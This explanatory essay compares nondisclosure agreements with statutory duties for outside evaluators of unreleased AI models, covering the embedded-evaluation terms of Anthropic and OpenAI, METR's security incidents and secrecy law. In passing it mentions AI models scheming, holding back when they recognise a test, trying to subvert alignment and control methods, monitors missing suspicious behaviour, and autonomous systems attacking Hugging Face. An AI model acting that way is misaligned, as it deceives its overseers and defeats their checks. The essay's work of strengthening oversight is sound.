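# Nondisclosure agreements versus statutory duties for outside evaluators of unreleased AI models

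## Outside testing before release, and two ways to bind the tester

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, often let an outside organisation test a new model before its public release, which is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The outside evaluator may check whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people who oversee it, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. These developers run such tests themselves, but they also want to launch the model, so an outsider has less reason to hope that the tests find no problems.

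An unreleased model is a valuable secret, so the developer wants the evaluator legally bound before the test starts. Today developers usually do this with a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the evaluator promises to keep what it learns secret and to use it only for agreed purposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the contracts behind these tests as bespoke and confidential, with terms that regulators and the public rarely see. The alternative is legislation that gives a qualified evaluator defined rights and duties, much as the law does for financial auditors.

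The choice has become more pressing. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* on 6 December that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Someone must still decide how long the auditors get, what they may see and what they may publish.

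### Who does the testing

Three private organisations and two government institutes come up most often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It relies on donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

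Apollo Research studies scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Investors are paying for a line of safety products, and philanthropy still covers part of the research. Apollo generally asks developers to pay a market rate for evaluations and refuses fees that depend on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio tests whether models give people harmful biological capabilities. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, list its income as a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, other research grants, licences that developers buy for its tests, and government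 contracts in the US and the EU. All three organizations take something from developers, if only free computing, and none can test an unreleased model until its developer gives them access.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller and belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, part of it a loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says the centre's staff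 had also begun reporting informally to the White House, and gives the centre a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### From agreement to publication

The developer and evaluator first agree on which risks the evaluator will examine, what it will receive and whether it will be paid, and the evaluator signs a nondisclosure agreement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment doesn't depend on the results.

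Next the developer gives the evaluator access, usually through a connection to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. White-box access adds all of them and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further). Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators got only black-box access.

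A developer can make black-box testing more informative without exposing the model's internals. OpenAI has given some evaluators the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. It has given others versions with fewer safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Whatever the depth of access, the checkpoint tested may differ from the version released, and the findings then apply to the release only as far as the two are similar.

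Much of the testing is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the evaluator gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Telling these apart takes time and often requires reading the model's chain of thought. The evaluator also restricts access to the work among its own staff. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's outputs (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

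The evaluator then drafts a report. OpenAI has argued that the most useful reports include the result, the claim the test examined, and the evidence that the result is valid.

The draft usually goes to the developer for review before publication. The developer looks for errors and for information it wants to keep secret, and may ask for changes, a delay or redactions (removal of specific information from the public version). How binding these requests are depends on the contract. OpenAI's standard terms require its written approval. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a 2026 pilot with several companies and sent them a late draft of its public report one week ahead as a notice, without asking for approval at that stage.

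Results may appear in a summary in the system card (the document a developer issues with a new model), in a separate report by the evaluator, or in both. Some outside work does not follow this sequence. Developers sometimes ask outsiders to check their methods instead of testing the model, and a few now host embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems and people.

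### How a nondisclosure agreement works

What an evaluator must keep secret depends on how the NDA defines confidential information. A narrow definition covers only what the developer hands over, while a broad one also covers whatever the evaluator produces with it, including the evaluator's own findings. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published use a broad definition for work on unreleased models. Most NDAs exclude information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, that came lawfully from someone else, or that the evaluator worked out independently.

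A clause on permitted use then limits the evaluator to the agreed test. Without further permission, an evaluator that has seen two rivals' unreleased models may not use one to interpret the other, or draw on either to tell a legislator where the field is heading. The restriction also affects ordinary conversation. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and warns that even confirming that METR lacks access to something reveals information.

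A bare NDA doesn't allow the evaluator to publish, so the parties have to write an exception, usually in the form of pre-publication review. Depending on the wording, the developer can delay a report through a right to comment, remove material through a right to redact certain categories, such as trade secrets, or block the report if the contract requires its approval.

The promise of secrecy commonly lasts a few years or, for trade secrets, as long as they stay secret. OpenAI's excerpts set a general term of two years, which is long compared with the pace of releases. A warning about an unreleased model is of little use once several successors are on sale. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists eight OpenAI models that Apollo assessed between August 2025 and September 2026.

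If the evaluator breaks its promise, or seems about to, the developer can go to court. It may claim damages (money to compensate for its loss), but it must then prove how much the leak cost, which is hard to do for a test result. An injunction, a court order forbidding the disclosure, is more useful because a court can grant it before anything is published, and anyone who defies it risks punishment for contempt. Many NDAs include a statement that money would be an inadequate remedy, to make an injunction easier to get.

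A developer's strongest sanction is probably to not invite an evaluator back to test the next model. No contract lists this sanction, and the developer can use it without alleging a breach, proving a loss or giving a reason. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. METR has said openly that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced how it designed its 2026 pilot. A developer that drops a respected evaluator may have to explain itself, which gives it some reason to keep the evaluator. But the developer still has more leverage, because it can turn to other evaluators while the evaluator can't get that developer's model anywhere else.

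These clauses all restrain the evaluator, but none requires the developer to provide a checkpoint, provide it by a certain date or allow the findings to be released. An evaluator that wants those commitments has to negotiate them separately. For example, it could ask for ten working days with a near-final checkpoint, including access to the chain of thought, and the freedom to publish its findings with only trade secrets redacted.

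Even with such promises in writing, a developer can enforce the contract more easily than an evaluator can. A developer can point to commercial harm from a leak, but an evaluator that gets three days instead of ten has lost almost nothing that a court would measure in money. Members of the public who might have gained from another week of testing are not parties to the contract and generally cannot sue on it.

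### How a statutory duty works

A legislature creates a statutory duty, often with a regulator filling in the detail. The parties do not negotiate it, and it binds everyone who fits the description in the law. This matters in a field where participation is voluntary and, as Brundage and colleagues observe, concentrated among a few developers, because a contract cannot bind a company that refuses to sign. A regulator or prosecutor can enforce the duty with fines, criminal charges or the loss of a licence, without waiting for one party to sue the other. Some statutes also let the injured party sue.

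The parties usually cannot waive a statutory duty by agreement. The clearest statutes expressly void any contrary contract term. If a statute doesn't address waiver, a court may have to decide whether a right exists for the evaluator's own benefit, in which case the evaluator may be able to waive it, or to protect the public, in which case the evaluator generally cannot. Statutory duties are also harder to update when a new kind of model appears, because amending a statute can take years, while two parties can rewrite a contract in a week.

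A government institute does not automatically have a statutory right of access to models, so its staff can owe secrecy under the law and still need a company's consent to see anything. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers, and the government renegotiated the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's AI plans, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

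A full statutory status for evaluators would have four parts, including a right of access and a duty of secrecy. The right of access would oblige the developer to provide the models, documents or staff interviews listed in the law by a set date. The duty of secrecy would serve the same purpose as an NDA, but the state would enforce it. Because a breach could bring a fine or prosecution, evaluators would have a stronger reason to prevent leaks, and developers would have a weaker excuse for withholding information.

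The law could make reporting a right or a duty, and the choice affects existing contracts. NDAs commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, as OpenAI's excerpts do. If evaluators had a duty to report a serious danger to a regulator, an ordinary NDA would therefore already allow the report. If they only had a right to report, the NDA might still forbid it, and the statute would have to add that no contract can take the right away. The law would also have to name the recipient, because a confidential report to a regulator is a much more limited disclosure than a public one.

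Rules on qualification and independence would determine who can hold the status. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set minimum standards of competence and independence and to accredit or supervise auditors, while private organisations do the auditing. They argue that governments struggle to keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as the technology changes. Their proposals include mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and safe harbours, which protect good-faith testers from legal liability. Such rules would require decisions about present arrangements, including METR's free model access, Apollo's fees and SecureBio's licences.

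A legislature can enact any of the four without the others, and some combinations would be worse than none. Secrecy penalties alone would put the evaluator at risk of prosecution without giving them any more access to the model. Accreditation alone would certify evaluators whom developers could still turn away. A duty to report without a right of access might backfire, since a developer could protect itself by showing the evaluator less. Access without a power to report is harder to judge. The evaluator could still persuade the developer to fix a problem, but the public would have no way of knowing whether the developer had fixed it.

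### Time, access and publication

Three questions apply to any of these arrangements, contractual or statutory. The first is how much time the evaluator gets between receiving a checkpoint close to the final model and the last moment when a finding could still change the launch. The second is how much access the evaluator has, which can range from the model's outputs alone to its internals and the developer's own test results, records and staff. The third is what the evaluator may publish and when, and whether readers can tell that something is missing.

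An NDA directly governs only what evaluators can publish. It can also help them get access, because a developer will show more to someone it can sue. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material on site, with part of the audit team, under an especially restrictive NDA. An NDA does not give evaluators more time to test. A statute could address publication, access and time, but a legislature can specify a number of days far more easily than it can define adequate access to a technology that changes every few months.

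## What published agreements between developers and private evaluators say

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published the main terms of some contracts with private evaluators. The contracts require evaluators to keep information secret, as an NDA would, but they also commit the companies to giving evaluators access. The companies announced them in October and November 2026, after their chief executives had made public promises about outside evaluation.

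### The September 2026 pledges

In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) both during training and in the finished model. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator and cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for its rivals. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment and then attacks it.

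Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). His promise came soon after the field learned how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft made similar calls within days. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter by evaluators and academics, welcomed these calls on 18 September.

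The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the source of the end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That is a much weaker commitment than employee-like access, since a company could meet it with a conventional test of a finished model. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from the stronger promise.

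### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started work inside the company. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), gives the fullest account of the terms. The six get company hardware, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

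Anthropic withholds a few predefined categories of information from METR, such as customer data, material under lawyer–client privilege, and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It argues for withholding the architecture because METR also works with other companies, a leak would do a lot of damage, and the architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. When it does matter, employees can seek explicit approval to share it.

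The contract covers only the small team, which METR has to keep separate from the rest of its staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic from a leak to a competitor. It probably also prevents METR from combining what its staff learn at Anthropic with what they learn at OpenAI, although METR is one of the few organisations that could otherwise compare the two.

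METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's risk level, incidents and how the company runs its safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage belongs to a category, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports. METR's protection against an overbroad reading is that it may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, and what access and information it received.

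It isn't clear how narrow the categories are in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, describes a broader right, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Work on the assessment began on 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the parties may have agreed its terms before the October announcement. Outsiders can't tell which wording will govern the next report.

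### Lesser rights for Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels, and only METR has reached the top one. At the first level, Anthropic decides what information an evaluator needs for a narrow question, and the evaluator can publish only with Anthropic's approval. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of category redactions as METR and equally free to comment on them. The third level adds employee-like access but no further publication rights. Anthropic's other partners are at an early stage, with less information and narrower publication rights, but the company eventually wants several evaluators at the top level.

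For its July 2026 review of the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic also answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, but it could still veto or redact the review. SecureBio is now reviewing the equivalent section of a later report, and Anthropic says it will then consider a project with broader access.

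Anthropic directly pays the consultancy Accenture, with its specialist AI unit Faculty, for work that includes testing models and checking safeguards. It would prefer the money to come from government or a fund with several contributors, but neither source of funding exists yet, as 春夏冬 reports. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits such as METR, which would fund the work themselves.

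METR also worked under a veto until recently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of Anthropic's August risk report. It was published on 20 October, five days after the new terms came out, but Anthropic had engaged the three METR staff members before then. They disclose that Anthropic could block publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. A veto can still influence a report without anyone using it, since an evaluator may leave something out to avoid a dispute, and no disclosure statement would reveal that.

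### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). Shared protocols cover matters such as a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Before an evaluator publishes, OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

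As written, Apollo Research's agreement is the most ambitious of the four. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One report will cover the claim about training, and a second will cover the other three.

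For the training report, OpenAI has promised to give Apollo selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, and the output of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo will also be able to speak to researchers who can explain this material.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. For example, if Apollo found that a monitor missed most of the suspicious behaviour in a test, OpenAI could not demand that Apollo remove the finding simply because it was embarrassing, but it might be able to remove the supporting numbers and transcripts. Readers would then see the conclusion and a statement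 that the evidence was missing, and would have to rely on Apollo's reputation.

Under a further rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system stopped working for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if it has access to them, or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If Apollo can't establish the gap and OpenAI refuses to attest to it, the report could mention the refusal but presumably not the gap.

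The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be wrong and a formal statement commits the company to an answer. But it also gives OpenAI considerable control over facts that employees remember but no one has written down. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

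METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run, using checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a second project, a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire's work is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which seems right.

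Transluce has disclosed the most about its contract. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish those requests and say which ones OpenAI declined. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach that committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings.

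Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, which limits a central purpose of embedding. The public can eventually test a released model but has almost no other way to learn about an internal one. The board committee will see the results, so they may still lead OpenAI to change what it does, but outsiders will not be able to check whether that happens.

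Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow. She said that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a broader assessment for early 2027, but the details are not final.

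### The terms side by side

The table compares the three arrangements with the most published detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk level, incidents, safeguards | Subversion in training, tests and internal use; whether OpenAI could detect it | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| People | Six | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each |
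| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team, minus listed exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, data, records and staff | A handful of models with chain of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Grounds for redaction | Categories fixed in advance; Anthropic decides what fits | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
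| Delay | None mentioned | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI sees the report first and can request one |
| Veto | None | None over the findings | None overall, but no results on internal-only models |
| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages openness | Publishable only if OpenAI attests or Apollo confirms independently | No separate rule announced |
| Comment on redactions | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including their effect on conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected conclusions |
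| Payment | None; Anthropic has supplied free tokens | Apollo's usual policy is to charge a market rate | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

The agreements differ most in how they define access. Anthropic lets evaluators see what its own risk team can see, with listed exceptions, while OpenAI lists what they need to answer an agreed question. If an evaluator discovers halfway through that an unlisted database matters, one working at Anthropic can in principle open it, while one at OpenAI has to ask. Evaluators often don't know at the start which records will be important, so this difference could matter more than how many weeks they have.

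Both companies let evaluators describe redactions, which would have been a notable concession a year earlier. Readers who know that a company removed evidence can give the report less weight or press for the missing evidence. But METR notes in its November assessment that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

These are summaries, and the parties chose what to include. Neither Transluce's list nor 春夏冬's account of the Anthropic terms covers who can end the access, on what grounds and with how much notice. Both also omit what the evaluator would owe for a breach, how long its duty of secrecy lasts, and whether it may take an urgent concern to a regulator or answer a legislator's questions without the developer's consent. The full list of Anthropic's redaction categories is missing too. The published terms therefore explain a good deal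 about how the two sides cooperate but include very little about what would happen if they came into conflict.

### What evaluators ask for, and what developers prefer

More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluators, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which lists five minimum conditions. The new agreements meet some of these conditions better than others.

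The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a highly privileged employee, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, except to data about customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes close, but it excludes model architecture, which those exceptions don't cover. Apollo's access through pre-approved contacts falls well short of what the signatories want. They also ask for several evaluators with different expertise, who should be able to report where they disagree with each other and with the company. OpenAI partly meets this request by choosing four organisations, but each has a separate question to study, so they will have few chances to disagree with each other.

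On transparency, they would limit the scope of NDAs and give evaluators prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board. They would allow redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, through a time-limited process. Transluce can contact a board committee, but its agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns.

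The signatories do not consider an evaluator independent if an AI company owns or governs it, has other significant business with it, or makes its payment depend on its findings. Goodfire might have failed that test if OpenAI had bought it. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The signatories also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering report. Neither Transluce's published terms nor those reported for METR include such protection.

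The letter cites AEF-1, the same forum's standard for minimum operating conditions in outside evaluations, as an example of how to standardize such terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under in its OpenAI pilot. This helps readers compare evaluations consistently, but documenting a condition does not oblige a developer to grant it. The signatories want such conditions "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which a voluntary standard cannot achieve alone.

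METR published its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR seeks the right to disclose whether a developer redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on what was removed. In March, METR (2026) had gone further by comparing the public and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. It judged the redactions on several criteria, including their scope and whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound.

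METR has accepted review by developers where it thinks the stakes allow. After its 2025 report on GPT-5, a METR staff member, Sato, listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said the redactions did not affect the conclusions, and defended the review as reasonable for a public report that was not meant as formal oversight. That defence is harder to apply to embedded work, because Amodei and others have presented such work as a way to verify what companies do.

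Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a final checkpoint is inadequate because some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo therefore asked in September for access equivalent to an employee's. In November it accepted less access and called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. Apollo treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public as essential, and calls this meta-transparency.

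The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, described its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum favours giving evaluators the minimum information necessary and protecting intellectual property such as training data and model weights. It wants evaluators to sign confidentiality agreements and to show that they can handle privileged access before they get any. It also wants developers to engage evaluators at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful result.

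The Forum's minimum-necessary approach requires an evaluator to justify each request, whereas employee-equivalent access requires the developer to justify each refusal. The minimum-necessary approach suits a narrow job, such as rerunning a test to check a developer's result, but works badly for finding unknown problems, because nobody can say in advance what information is necessary. The Forum's report partly supports this criticism. It notes that replication may need a nearly identical model and comprehensive documentation of the original procedure, which evaluators often struggle to get. The report also presents its recommendations as current practice because no agreed standards existed, and OpenAI was still pointing out the lack of standards more than a year later.

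### How METR keeps secrets

The case for minimum access depends largely on how likely evaluators are to leak. METR, which has published more than most evaluators about its precautions, assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. It puts the level in the names of Slack channels and documents so that nobody has to remember it. The strictest level covers non-public models, including their abilities, the timing of an evaluation and the identity of the developer. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its software that only the people on that project can open.

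Much of METR's policy concerns conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews. The policy also warns about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, thin walls, and bets on public prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge. METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses. These habits limit what the public hears. A staff member may say that a developer's published safety policy lacks a recommended component, but should avoid saying, except in an official communication, that no developer is close to a certain ability. Policymakers would often like to hear that kind of judgement.

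The precautions have not always worked. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one, in March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the AI-written app silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice partly because its tests normally use a lot of computing, and partly because the developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no bill to limit spending.

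The second incident came closer to the sort of leak developers fear. In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up credentials. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left a way into a database of unpublished evaluation data, which accidentally included some output from sensitive models. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything.

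METR investigated with its security consultants and believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information to an attacker. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending. It also showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. The incidents give developers a reason to keep sensitive data off an evaluator's servers. They are a weaker argument against letting evaluators see the same data on the developer's own premises and equipment, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI now use.

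### Whether revocable access can be a check

Gyges published the most direct criticism of these arrangements on 16 September, a month before Anthropic released its terms. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges considers the last point the least important, but it is the most relevant to the choice between a contract and a statute. A bank cannot opt out of legally required supervision, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they are too difficult. On this view, that knowledge influences them even if Anthropic never threatens to remove them.

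The other charges make the threat more plausible. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges estimates that the free tokens METR gets from developers are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also links METR's past funding to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that METR has mostly cut that tie. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. Its November assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

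Donations pay for most of METR's work, so it would not close if it lost Anthropic's goodwill. It could also continue some of its work on the industry. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models from 2025 that it did without company involvement. But METR could not repeat the embedded work at issue here from outside the company.

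A stronger reply is that METR can be useful without the power to stop Anthropic, so long as it can tell others what it found. Anthropic gave up its veto, and if it expelled METR after a critical report, METR could presumably describe the access it had lost. METR has already published criticism under worse terms. In November it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted much of the key evidence, which gave outsiders something to pursue. On 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026), the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, asked for the unredacted version in confidence, after Anthropic had declined an earlier request. But Byrne could only ask, which rather supports Gyges's point that somebody needs the authority to insist.

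METR's critical reports are also limited evidence that the threat of removal has no effect. There are few of them, and outsiders cannot see what an evaluator decided not to write. The developers most likely to punish criticism may also be those that never give evaluators access.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, permanent access would not by itself make METR equivalent to a bank supervisor, since it would have no agreed standard to enforce. It would be more important for evaluators to publish their evidence, so that other researchers can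 dispute their interpretation. Redaction would then be a more serious problem than revocability, at least for now.

Anthropic itself describes its arrangement as voluntary, says all frontier companies should make similar arrangements, and has set 15 December as its target for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence, EconoTimes reports. Without any new law, Anthropic could also commit by contract to a fixed term of, say, two years, and agree to end it early only for a serious security breach. METR could then publish an unwelcome report in the first year without risking its access in the second, although it would still need Anthropic's consent to renew.

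## Government institutes: secrecy set by law, access set by agreement

The law binds staff at CAISI and the UK's AISI to secrecy, but they have mostly seen unreleased models because companies agreed to give them access. In June 2026 the US government found a way to put real pressure on companies, but used it to control releases rather than to strengthen its testers' rights.

### What officials may not disclose

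In the US, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose certain business information "to any extent not authorized by law". It covers a company's trade secrets, its "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", and financial details such as the source of its income. An offender faces up to a year in prison, a fine (at most $100,000 under the general sentencing rules) or both, and must be removed from their job. The act also covers what officials learn through "any examination or investigation", so a CAISI researcher's own test results could count if they reveal how a company's model works.

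Prosecutors rarely use the act, and it mainly affects what agencies release. A developer cannot sue under it, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), but it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to publish its information. The act generally does not cover outside contractors, so an agency has to bind them by contract.

The British rules are more scattered. The Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave, and the usual penalty is discipline or dismissal. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors as well as staff and carries up to two years in prison, but it covers only a few kinds of information, such as defence, intelligence, international relations and material likely to lead to a crime. It might cover a working method for getting a model to help with cyberattacks,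 but probably not the model's launch date. Under the National Security Act 2023, disclosing a trade secret to benefit a foreign power carries a sentence of up to 14 years. For most other commercial secrets, a developer has to rely on the general law of confidence and any agreements AISI has signed, much as it would with an ordinary NDA.

Freedom-of-information law, which lets anyone request government records, applies to both institutes. In the US, Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), commercial information qualifies as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, which a testing agreement can supply. The company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive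 harm. In the UK, section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 protects information that the government received in confidence. Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding the information.

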